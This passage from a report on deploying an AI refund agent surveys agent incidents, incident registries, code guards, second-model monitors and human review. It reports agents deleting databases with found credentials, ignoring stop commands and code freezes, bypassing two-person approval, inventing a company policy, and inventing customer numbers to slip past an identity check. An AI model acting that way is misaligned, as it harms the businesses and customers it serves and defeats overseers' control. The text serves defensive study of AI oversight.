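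Abdelwahab says Railway handled the agent's request exactly as it would have handled one from an automated script. A script with that token and the wrong volume number would have done the same damage, but a script is much less likely to have taken the steps that led to the request. An ordinary script stops with an error message when it encounters a faulty login. Programmers wouldn't write one that searches unrelated files for a password and then deletes something, and if one did, a reviewer would notice the delete command. The token had too many permissions from the day Crane created it, but it did no harm until an agent used it.

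Railway has since changed its system so that customers can undo any deletion for 48 hours. Its website already worked that way, but the older route that the agent used did not.

### A Swedish television season, October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, about five weeks before its premiere. According to the paper's sources, the production company Mastiff had given the agent access to the server that held the material. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the season to 2027.

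TV4's explanation became more definite over the following days. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that a spokesman first confirmed a "technical breakdown" and said he knew nothing about any AI. Later that day the programme director, Mia Lindqvist, denied that an AI agent had acted independently and blamed human error and a backup that had not worked. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) points out that this did not rule out a person making the mistake while using an AI tool. Five days after the first story, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4 had investigated and found human error with no AI involved.

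TV4's version is better supported because it is based on an investigation, while the original story relied on unnamed sources. It is not conclusive, since TV4 has an interest in the matter and none of these reports quotes Mastiff. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, still repeated the original story after the denial, giving TV4's explanation directly below the headline and then telling readers that an AI agent deleted the season.

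A script with access to the server could have deleted the files, but TV4 says a person did. Either way, a working backup would have made the deletion a minor nuisance. The raw footage survived, so the editors could start again.

### A registry of agent incidents

Kumar and colleagues searched systematically for such cases in 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records, the press and older incident databases, and found 602 candidates. After they merged duplicates, 487 records remained of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needs a working link and a supporting quotation, which establish that somebody made the claim, but the claim may still be false.

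The registry separates *realised harm*, where a person or organisation suffered a consequence, from *demonstrated capability*, where somebody showed that harm was possible. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry lists this as demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
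|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38 percent) involve realised harm. Among the 336 in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 81 (24 percent) do. This second share depends mostly on how many weaknesses researchers choose to publish, so it does not show how often agent failures do harm. It rose to 31 percent when Kumar and colleagues left out the website that had supplied the most records, and to 40 percent when they left out the ten largest sources.

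The same problem affects what looks like the registry's most useful result. Real harm occurred in 8 percent of the records about assistants and about agents that need approval for their actions, but in 54 percent of those about fully autonomous agents. But most records in the first two groups come from researchers who disclosed or demonstrated weaknesses, while most of those about fully autonomous agents come from actual attacks and failures. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every group had the same mix of sources, the shares ranged only from 34 to 45 percent and did not rise steadily with autonomy.

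The failures without an attacker matter most for a refund desk, because they can happen when no one means the retailer harm. Many of the 92 involve self-driving vehicles or other machines that don't use generative AI. A generative system took the action in 38 of them, according to the registry's more detailed counts, and 34 of those did real harm. The mechanisms include destructive commands, as at Replit, and publishing something nobody had asked for. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a well-known safety test. All 1,054 of its cases contain an attacker's hidden instruction, so an agent could pass every one and still delete a database when no attacker is involved.

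The registry contains much less information about how protective barriers performed. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't indicate whether any barrier held or failed, and no record includes how much access the agent's tools had. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what the collection shows.

### Twelve ways to fail

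Wang and colleagues searched two older collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for the names of 98 agent products, the label "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they read the sources for the remaining 950 candidates and kept 695 incidents in which an agent in actual use had failed in its dealings with people. They also checked 280 records that the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all.

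Their definition of an agent is broad and includes chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot. The 242 incidents they classify as high autonomy are closer to the refund desk. In these the agent took the lead, and people only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. The researchers sorted all 695 incidents into 12 overlapping types of failure, of which these are the six most common:

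| Type of failure | All 695 incidents | 242 high-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user had asked for | 261 | 91 |
| People could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it | 224 | 40 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had further effects | 152 | 38 |
| People did not know that they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
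| The user could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| The failure was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |

Having no chance to intervene is the sixth most common type overall but the second most common at high autonomy. Wang and colleagues caution that their counts are based on the public record, which may overrepresent severe outcomes and consumer products. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so some differences may reflect newer technology or changes in what journalists cover.

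Several individual cases involve agents that handled requests, as a refund desk does. Cursor's customer support agent, which signed its replies "Sam", explained a login fault by citing a company policy that did not exist, and some customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. A Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks let customers talk it into lower prices and free goods until the business had no money left. An agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request that sounded like routine administration.

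In other cases, existing safeguards failed. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's special access rights and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A safety researcher at Meta used her phone to repeatedly order an agent to stop deleting her email, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and shut it down, it had deleted more than 200 messages. A survey of safeguards would probably have listed both the two-person rule and the stop command as working.

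### Why incident counts do not give a failure rate

To turn a number of reported failures into a rate, the retailer would need two further figures:

failure rate = reported failures / (share of failures that become public × number of runs).

Suppose that in one year the press reports three bulk refunds by agents at other shops, and that comparable agents handle 100 million refund requests. If every bulk refund becomes public, the rate is 0.03 per million requests, a hundredth of the retailer's break-even rate of three per million. If only one in 100 becomes public, the rate equals the break-even rate. The retailer doesn't know the number of requests or the share of bulk refunds that becomes public, so the same three reports could support either decision.

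That share is probably small for ordinary companies, which have little reason to publicise an expensive mistake. Errors that staff catch in time rarely become public either, and Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report a barrier that worked. On the other hand, an accident attracts more attention if an AI may have caused it. A failed backup at a Swedish production company would hardly have made international news if an agent hadn't been involved. Incident collections therefore can't show whether agents fail more often than scripts. A rising yearly count isn't good evidence of growing danger either, because companies are also using more agents. Aviation has long faced the same limits. NASA collects voluntary reports of flight safety problems and warns that they can't be used to estimate how often such problems occur.

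Incident reports are much stronger evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it happens. One case is enough to refute a claim that a failure is impossible. When Crane told Railway's chief executive about the deletion, the chief executive replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had tests for it.

### Data from agents in use

Surveys of practitioners help explain why public disasters are fairly rare. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Melissa Pan and colleagues, drew on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 case studies. It found that 68 percent of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74 percent depended mainly on human evaluation. Practitioners named reliability as their biggest development challenge. The survey dates from 2025, and companies may well give newer agents more freedom.

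If most agents work under close supervision, their good record is weak evidence that an agent can safely pay refunds unattended. A limit of ten steps would not protect the refund desk either, because the agent needs only about five tool calls to answer the kettle message, and the last one pays out the money. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with a single call.

Anthropic's study has a denominator, since it classified 0.8 percent of its customers' tool calls as irreversible, but it did not count losses, so it can't provide a failure rate either. A useful rate would need counts of both losses and runs, such as the number of wrong payments among three million unattended refunds. Even then, it would apply to the retailer only if the other company's tools, limits and customers were similar.

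The retailer can collect both numbers once its agent is in use by logging every run and every loss. Before that, it can turn other companies' incidents into tests. To imitate PocketOS, testers could make the refund tool reject the agent's login and leave a more powerful password in a file the agent can read. To imitate Replit, they could add a line to the policy suspending all refunds for the day, then have a sympathetic customer ask for a refund on a broken kettle. To imitate the vending business, they could have the same customers come back for weeks and keep asking for a little more. The retailer should also apply the lesson from Sweden by restoring last night's backup and checking that it works, which doesn't require an agent.

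## Checks that ordinary code enforces at run time

The freeze at Replit failed because it existed only as an instruction in a conversation. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that every rule in an agent's instructions has this weakness, because the model may not follow it, whereas a rule in ordinary code applies every time the code runs.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) gives an example from the retail tasks in τ-bench, where the policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to her PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, although its instructions contained the policy. If the payment tool had compared the PayPal account with the original payment method, it would have blocked the refund regardless of her demands.

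Code that does this is a *guard*, a simpler component that checks an agent's proposed action and can block it.

### Trusting the agent or trusting the guard

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two perspectives on assurance. On the *trustworthiness* perspective, developers try to assure the learned component itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal safeguards and testing. On the *dependability* perspective, they assume as little as possible about that component and surround it with simpler ones that they can assure by conventional methods, much as engineers have long done with bought-in software of uncertain origin. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the second because nobody understands a trained model well enough to justify strong claims about it, but they accept that many systems need some of both.

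Simplex, a design that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, follows the dependability perspective. A complex controller runs the machine and performs well, but there is only weak evidence that it is safe, so a simple, well-understood controller stands by. A small piece of code monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller can't bring it to safety. In an aircraft, for example, the code has to switch before a dive becomes too steep for the simple controller to correct.

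The refund desk is an easier case, because it's nearly always safe to do nothing for a few hours. If the guard blocks a refund, it can send the request to staff, or to the old rules engine if the customer has filled in the form. But the guard has to act before the money leaves, since the retailer may not be able to recover it.

### Four rules for the refund desk

The retailer could start with these rules:

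- The agent can't issue a refund until the customer has entered a one-time code, which the retailer sends to the email address on the account. It can then refund only orders on that account.
- A refund, together with any earlier refunds for the same item, can't exceed the price the customer paid for it.
- The agent's refunds can't exceed $2,000 in total on any day.
- The agent's delete tool only moves a record to a separate store for 30 days. Another program, which the agent can't start, erases it afterwards.

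The rules don't help if the agent can pay or delete without going through the guard. PocketOS's agent found a powerful password in an unrelated file, so only the guard should hold the login for the payment service. The retailer must either put the recall tool through the same checks or remove it.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that guards add complexity and can themselves cause failures. For example, if the emails with the one-time codes arrive an hour late, the guard will delay every honest customer by an hour.

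### One rule as a state machine

A *state machine* describes a component by the states it can be in and the events that move it between them. The identity rule needs two states:

| Current state | Event | Guard's response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not identified | Agent requests a refund | Block | Not identified |
| Not identified | Customer enters the correct code | Record the account | Identified |
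| Identified | Agent requests a refund on the recorded account | Pass to the other three rules | Identified |
| Identified | Agent requests a refund on another account | Block | Identified |
| Either | Run ends | Forget the account | Not identified |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged. If a customer persuades the agent that she has already identified herself, the agent may write that she has, but only the software that compares the two codes can produce the event that changes the state.

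It's now possible to prove that the rule holds for every output of the agent:

1. Every run starts in the state "not identified".
2. Only a correct code changes the state to "identified".
3. The guard lets a refund through only in the state "identified", and only for the recorded account.
4. Every refund therefore comes after a correct code for the same account.

The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or how likely any of its outputs are. It covers messages nobody has thought of, and it still applies after a model update, which would require the retailer to repeat its tests of the agent.

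It does depend on the guard's code matching the table and on every payment going through the guard. An assessor can inspect both, as she would for the rules engine. It also assumes that only the customer can read email sent to the address on the account. If the agent has a tool for changing addresses, a fraudster could persuade it to enter his own address, and the code would then go to him. The guard would have to control that tool as well.

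### What a $2,000 limit does

The whole refund desk pays out roughly $100,000 a day, so a $2,000 limit suits a trial in which the agent handles about 40 requests a day.

Suppose the daily limit is the only rule in force, and the agent starts to refund $38 to each of the 2,600 people who bought a kettle. After 52 refunds, the total is $1,976. The next refund would raise it to $2,014, so the guard blocks it and every later refund that day. The retailer loses less than $2,000 instead of about $100,000. If nobody notices the fault for a week, the loss could reach $14,000.

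The limit also makes testing easier, because a smaller possible loss raises the break-even rate. With at most $2,000 at stake, about 20,000 clean runs would be enough to show that the agent stays below that rate, compared with a million without the limit.

If the agent takes over the whole desk, the daily limit has to rise to perhaps $150,000, and a bulk refund at nine in the morning would fit within it. The retailer then needs narrower limits, such as a maximum per customer. The identity rule would also stop the bulk refund, because the other buyers haven't entered a code.

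The guard can also fail when many copies of the agent run at once. Suppose the day's total is $1,950 and two copies each request a $40 refund. If the guard reads the total for both requests before recording either, it will approve both, and the total will reach $2,030. To prevent this, the guard has to check the total and add the new amount in one indivisible step. Kamath and colleagues similarly assume that no other process changes the data their system's rules refer to.

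A limit can also inconvenience honest customers. If a fraudster uses up the $2,000 in the morning, everyone else has to wait for staff that day.

Blocked requests can be a warning. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend monitoring *safety performance indicators*, the engineering term for smaller violations that may precede serious ones. If blocked refunds rise from two to 30 a day after a model update, the retailer should investigate even though it has lost no money.

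### What the guard lets through

Ana Lopez and Eva Lopez each buy a $38 kettle. Eva sends hers back, and the warehouse records "kettle, Lopez". Ana, who still has hers, asks for a refund. The agent finds the warehouse's note, assumes it refers to Ana, and refunds her.

The refund goes to the wrong customer even though it satisfies every rule. Ana has entered her code, the order is on her account, the amount is what she paid, and the day's total is below the limit.

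The retailer could prevent this mistake by printing the order number on each return label and having the guard compare the numbers. But no simple code can establish whether a kettle's lid is cracked. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same difficulty with vehicles. A conventional navigation system can check whether an unmanned aircraft is inside its permitted airspace, so engineers can assure a guard that keeps it there. A guard for a self-driving car must locate pedestrians, and it may have to rely on a learned component to do so.

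The four rules also don't cover what the agent writes, so it could still promise a customer a free kettle or turn down a valid claim.

### Guards that researchers have tested

Kamath and colleagues built a guard called Agent-C that enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions, such as identifying a customer before opening her order. Before each tool call, Agent-C checks whether the run could still satisfy the rules after that call. It does this with a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true. If the run could no longer satisfy the rules, the model has to produce a different call. The researchers proved that every call Agent-C allows obeys the rules it has been given.

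Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, surveyed 38 studies of formal rules and checks for agents, including Agent-C. The table combines Kamath and colleagues' results with two others from the survey:

| Guard and test | Effect on violations | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5, customer service | Compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% | Rose from 71.8% to 75.2% |
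| Agent-C with GPT-5, customer service | Compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% | Rose from 66.1% to 70.6% |
| ProbGuard, household tasks | Unsafe behaviour fell by 65% | 80.4% |
| TRIAD-SAFETY with two small models, customer service | Guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions | Below 5% in most settings, counting only safe and correct runs |

Agent-C's perfect compliance follows from the proof. In the experiment, agents also completed more tasks with the guard, whereas wrongly blocking many actions would have reduced that number. One reason for the increase is that a blocked call doesn't end the run, so the model can try a permitted one. The researchers also wrote 34 scenarios in which a customer wants something the policy forbids. On the retail ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guard did harm more than 20 percent of the time, while agents with Agent-C never did. By the 3/p rule, 34 runs without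 harm support an upper limit of only about one in 11 on the rate of harm, so the proof is much stronger evidence than the test, though it covers only the rules that somebody has written.

TRIAD-SAFETY blocked most unsafe actions, but its agents rarely finished their work. When it stopped them at the identity check, they often invented customer numbers to get past it, and they kept inventing more as the guard blocked each attempt. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it comes from one unreplicated study. Agent-C did much better on tasks from the same benchmark, perhaps because the models were stronger or because it steers them towards a permitted call. The refund desk could avoid the loop by sending a request to staff after three blocked attempts.

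Researchers have published little about how much delay these checks add. A fourth guard in the survey, AgentSpec, prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe runs by agents that write code, and it checks each rule in milliseconds. Dantas and colleagues found no timings for most of the other guards they compared, and no study that measured how much the guards slow a whole task. A state machine needs about the same time for each action, however long the run. The time needed to check a whole plan in advance can grow exponentially with the length of the rule, and the systems in the survey handled plans of only 5 to 30 actions. A refund takes about five tool calls, so checking each one as it comes should cause no noticeable delay.

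Simple checks can also make an agent stop when it is making no progress. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, gave a small model ten questions that each required four steps of research. Without checks, it answered none and kept going until it reached an external limit. With checks, it answered eight and declined two. Ordinary code made eight of the nine corrections, and a model acting as judge made the ninth. This was a pilot study with only 47 runs. Afoud and Wu also point out that a code check misses any error its rule doesn't describe.

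### Turning a written policy into rules

Somebody has to translate the retailer's policy from English into rules that code can enforce. A language model can do this quickly, but its translation may be grammatical and still have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were well formed in 96.1 percent of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8 percent. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. For rules about the order of events, accuracy ranged from 44 to 86 percent, depending on how the translation tool resolved ambiguities.

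Newer models should translate better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. A wrong translation is still dangerous, because the guard will enforce it as written. Suppose the policy requires an identity check before any refund, and the model translates this as "every run with a refund contains an identity check". The guard would then allow the agent to issue the refund first and check identity afterwards.

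People make such mistakes too. Kamath and colleagues call their rule for the PayPal case a faithful translation of the policy. The policy requires an existing gift card, but their rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". A refund could go to someone else's gift card unless the payment tool checks who owns it.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes using models to help write rules but warns that nobody should accept the results without validation. Staff can validate the refund desk's four rules by reading each one, trying to think of a harmful run that it would allow, and replaying a year of logged refunds to see which ones it would have blocked. A 40-page policy would be much harder to check this way.

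### What a probabilistic guarantee means

When no rule can settle a question with certainty, a guarantee can still hold with a stated probability. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a series of layers of checks, each with a contract. If a layer's assumption is true, its guarantee holds with probability p, and that guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption.

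The paper's example is a robot in a care home. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's request and the home's policy. The second checks that the robot is approved to work in the current conditions, and the third keeps its movements safe. The paper gives the layers illustrative success rates of 95, 90 and 92 percent. The failure rates of 5, 10 and 8 percent add up to 23 percent, so at least 77 percent of runs would be safe.

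This minimum holds however the layers' failures are related. If the failures were independent, the overall success rate would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or 78.7 percent. It could be higher if the first layer removes plans that would have caused failures in the later layers. For example, if those layers had success rates of 94 and 96 percent on the remaining plans, the overall rate would be 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 85.7 percent.

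Such a guarantee applies to the rate over many runs, so any particular run may still be unsafe. At 77 percent, up to 230,000 of a million runs could be unsafe. To keep bulk refunds below the break-even rate of three per million, a refund desk with three such layers would need their failure rates to add up to no more than that. If each layer may fail once in a million runs, the retailer needs about three million runs without a failure to support that rate for each layer.

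Like the figures from failure-free testing, the guarantee assumes that the mix of runs and the model stay the same. Standard statistical methods don't fit well, because each step of a run depends on earlier ones and several layers may use the same model. Bensalem and colleagues therefore describe their formulas as a target for certification, not as ready-to-use certificates. One formula is also wrong. The paper presents it as a lower limit, but in the robot example it gives 83.0 percent, which is higher than the 82.6 percent the paper calculates exactly from the same failure rates.

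A run is safe only if all three layers work, so fewer runs are unsafe when the layers fail on the same runs. But when one component is meant to catch another's mistakes, it is worst for both to fail on the same run.

### A second model as the guard

A second language model could look for mistakes that simple code can't detect, such as Ana Lopez's refund. Suppose the agent makes such a mistake in one run in 1,000, and the second model misses one mistake in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected mistake in 100,000 runs, or ten a year, but this is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of calculation simplistic. Testing can't establish independence with the confidence a critical system needs.

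In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, students at two universities worked separately to write 27 versions of the same program. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million test inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently.

Language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 models on each of several sets of tasks. When two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. This happened more between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models. On one set, a Google model and a model from the company Writer both got about 22 percent of the questions wrong, and they gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of these. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

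*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions in a test of more than 12,000. If each model had an independent 50 percent chance of failing a question, all 37 would fail it less than once in 100 billion times. Some of the 160 may have had errors in the answer key, and models may fail differently on refund requests than on exam questions. Even so, the evidence is against assuming that models fail independently, and more accurate models may be even less independent.

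Suppose, for example, that 1 percent of messages are confusing. The agent makes a mistake on 10 percent of these and almost never on the others, so it makes one mistake in 1,000 runs. The second model misses half the mistakes in confusing runs but only one in 200 in the rest. If testers plant mistakes in randomly chosen runs, they will find that it misses about 1 percent. But nearly all the agent's own mistakes occur in confusing runs, where the second model misses half of them. The retailer would have 500 undetected mistakes a year instead of the ten it would expect from the test. It should therefore measure the second model on mistakes the agent has actually made.

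A model can also be a worse guard than code on rules that code can check. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, a small language model that reads the policy in English and judges each proposed tool call. An agent based on the open model Qwen3-32B completed 25.5 percent of the retail tasks within the rules with no guard, 9.6 percent with DynaGuard, 37.4 percent with AgentSpec and 53.3 percent with Agent-C. DynaGuard also missed violations. In one run, it let an agent open a customer's order and disclose the details before she had identified herself. A larger guard model would probably do better.

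If the guard is simple code, the retailer doesn't need to assume that the guard and the agent fail independently. Suppose the agent proposes a forbidden refund in one run in 1,000, and inspection justifies 99 percent confidence that the guard has no fault. A guard with no fault blocks every forbidden refund, and at worst a faulty one lets them all through. The chance that a forbidden refund gets through in a given run is therefore at most 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. This figure expresses the assessor's confidence and isn't a long-run rate, because a faulty guard could let through a forbidden refund once in 1,000 runs for as long as the fault remains.

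A second model can still be useful between the agent and this guard. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar arrangement in nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it if it approaches unsafe conditions, and a highly assured shutdown system stops it if the others fail. The safety guarantee depends only on the shutdown system, but the limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer. At the refund desk, the second model could pass suspicious refunds to staff. If it caught half of the wrong ones, it would save money, but the $2,000 limit would have to hold without it.

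## Human review and gradual handover

Passing suspicious refunds to staff helps only if the staff notice what is wrong with them. Psychologists have studied similar work for decades, mostly with people who search X-rays and baggage scans, and have found that people are more likely to miss a problem when problems are rare. This casts doubt on the assurance companies often give that a person will catch an agent's rare errors.

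### How people miss rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured how often people overlook a target in a visual search. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

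Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts at work miss cancers more often when cancers are rare. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a city hospital. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers, and about 1 percent of all the cases they read in that period showed cancer. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session and missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work. Unlike in their normal work, the radiologists knew that the session was an experiment, but that should have made them less careful, if anything.

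Detection may get much worse when targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other things about equally well at any prevalence, but they demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. This effect was about as large in professionals as in novices. It was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right, probably because they were usually told they had correctly found nothing.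 Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the true average may be lower than the published one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes missed targets to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

A clerk who checks 450 of the refund agent's decisions a day would see about two ordinary errors a day and one bulk refund a year. Reading a refund is different from searching an X-ray, and the clerk should easily notice a payment to 2,600 people if the screen shows the total, but may well approve it if the screen shows only a tool name and a product code.

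Attempts to reduce misses of rare targets have had mixed results. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also caused more false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that misses fell readily when people could correct their last answer. The retailer could copy this by holding each approved refund for ten minutes so that the reviewer can reverse it.

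The retailer could also plant known mistakes among the refunds awaiting approval, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. If staff miss 15 of 50 planted mistakes, they probably miss about 30 percent of similar errors.

### Approving an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe and right to approve, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

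The software blog Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, in a test. The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic built the classifier and used the result to justify making it the default. Testers may also be less careful than people whose own files are at risk. Even so, reviewers would have to block several times as many dangerous commands to be much of a safeguard.

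Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Perhaps they read one plan more carefully than fifty commands, or perhaps a plan contains more to disagree with. Either way, the retailer would be wise to ask its staff to make a few important decisions rather than approve every tool call.

### Passing uncertain cases to staff

Under *selective deferral*, the agent decides cases when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. Suppose an early version of the refund agent would get 40 of 1,000 requests wrong. Staff take two minutes on each request they receive and get 2 percent wrong.

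| Agent passes on | Requests for staff | Staff time | Agent's remaining errors | Staff errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 h | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Confidence below 80% | 100 | 3 h 20 min | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Confidence below 95% | 300 | 10 h | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Confidence below 99% | 600 | 20 h | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 33 h 20 min | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Sending staff the 100 requests the agent is least confident about removes 20 of its errors and takes little more than three hours of work. Raising the confidence threshold from 95 to 99 percent doubles the work and increases total errors, because staff would get six of the 300 additional requests wrong, while the agent gets only three wrong. Deferral also makes the reviewers' task easier because errors are no longer rare in their queue. The agent would have gotten one in five of these 100 requests wrong, compared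 with one in 25 overall.

The agent makes its last four errors with more than 99 percent confidence, and no threshold below that level catches them. Often the same false information causes the error and raises the confidence. When the warehouse's note reads "kettle, Lopez", the agent is more confident that Ana Lopez has returned her kettle than it would be without the note. A customer who writes that everyone deserves their money back has made a clear request, so the agent may be just as confident about the bulk refund. The discrimination scores of current models show that their confidence is only a moderately good guide to which runs have failed.

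KnowNo, a planning system for robots, chooses its threshold in a more principled way. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, describe how it works:

1. The developers collect example instructions for which they know the correct action, and choose a success rate, such as 95 percent.
2. A language model scores several possible actions for each example. The developers set the threshold so that the correct action scores above it at the chosen rate.
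3. For a new instruction, the robot keeps every action that scores above the threshold.
4. If only one action is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user.

If new instructions resemble the examples, the method keeps the correct action at least 95 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the robot may be left with only one action, a wrong one, and carry it out without asking. To limit wrong actions to three per million, the developers would need more than 330,000 examples with known answers. With fewer, the method would have to keep every action, and the robot would have to ask every time.

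The retailer can catch some of the agent's confident errors by having staff review certain kinds of request, however confident the agent is. For example, it might send them every refund above $200 and every request that involves more than one customer.

### Adjusting the amount of checking

Samani and Atkeson review how a system should change its reliance on a language model as evidence about the model accumulates. Engineers already do this with noisy sensors. One of their rules is to check an output when acting on it directly has a higher expected loss than checking it first, including losses from the check's own mistakes.

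Suppose a check costs $1 of staff time and catches 70 percent of errors. If an ordinary refund has a 0.5 percent chance of a $20 error, checking it saves an average of 7 cents, which is less than the check costs. If a refund for a $600 sofa has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, checking it saves an average of $4.20, so the check is worth its cost. These savings would be smaller if the checker missed more errors. In one experiment that Samani and Atkeson cite, GPT-4 judged 100 plans for moving blocks and accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so 100 checks prevented only seven errors.

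If the agent does well for months, the retailer will be tempted to stop checking ordinary refunds entirely. It could not then notice a decline in the agent's performance. Samani and Atkeson recommend that it keep checking a random sample, which also allows a fair estimate of the total number of errors. Suppose staff check every large refund and a random 10 percent of small ones, and find five errors among the large refunds and three among the small. Each error found among the small refunds represents ten, so the estimated total is 35.

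They also advise making a new estimate after every model update. For rare but serious errors, they prefer an independently verified mechanism, such as the refund desk's guard. The evidence that adaptive reliance improves results comes from a few studies, mostly of optimisation, robot simulations and puzzles, so nobody yet knows how well it would work for refunds.

### Handing over in stages

The retailer can apply the same idea to the launch and reduce human checking only as the evidence improves:

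1. **Parallel running.** The agent receives copies of real requests and proposes decisions, but the rules engine and the staff still decide. Clerks examine the cases where the proposals differ from the actual decisions.
2. **Full review.** The agent handles 1 percent of requests, about 27 a day, and a clerk approves each refund before the money leaves.
3. **Sampling.** The agent pays refunds unattended, within the guard's limits, and clerks check a random 10 percent afterwards.

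Parallel running is safe because the agent's decisions don't take effect, but for the same reason it can't show how people would respond to the agent. If a refund agent asks which of two kettles broke, no customer is there to answer, and fraudsters can't adapt to an agent that never pays them.

The plan also needs a rule for returning to full review. Suppose that in the third stage the agent issues 2,000 refunds a month, staff check 200 of them, and the retailer expects 0.5 percent to be wrong. The retailer could return to full review whenever staff find four or more errors in the month's sample. If the error rate is still 0.5 percent, this will happen by chance in about 2 percent of months. If the rate has risen to 3 percent, the rule will detect the increase within a month 85 percent of the time, or about 60 percent if staff miss three errors in ten. The retailer should set this threshold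 before launch, because afterwards people will be tempted to find reasons not to count an error.

Reviewing a 10% sample of refunds does not protect against severe failures, because any given refund has a 90% chance of going unreviewed. A single bulk refund should trigger an immediate shutdown of the agent, regardless of the sample results.

### Utah's prescription renewals

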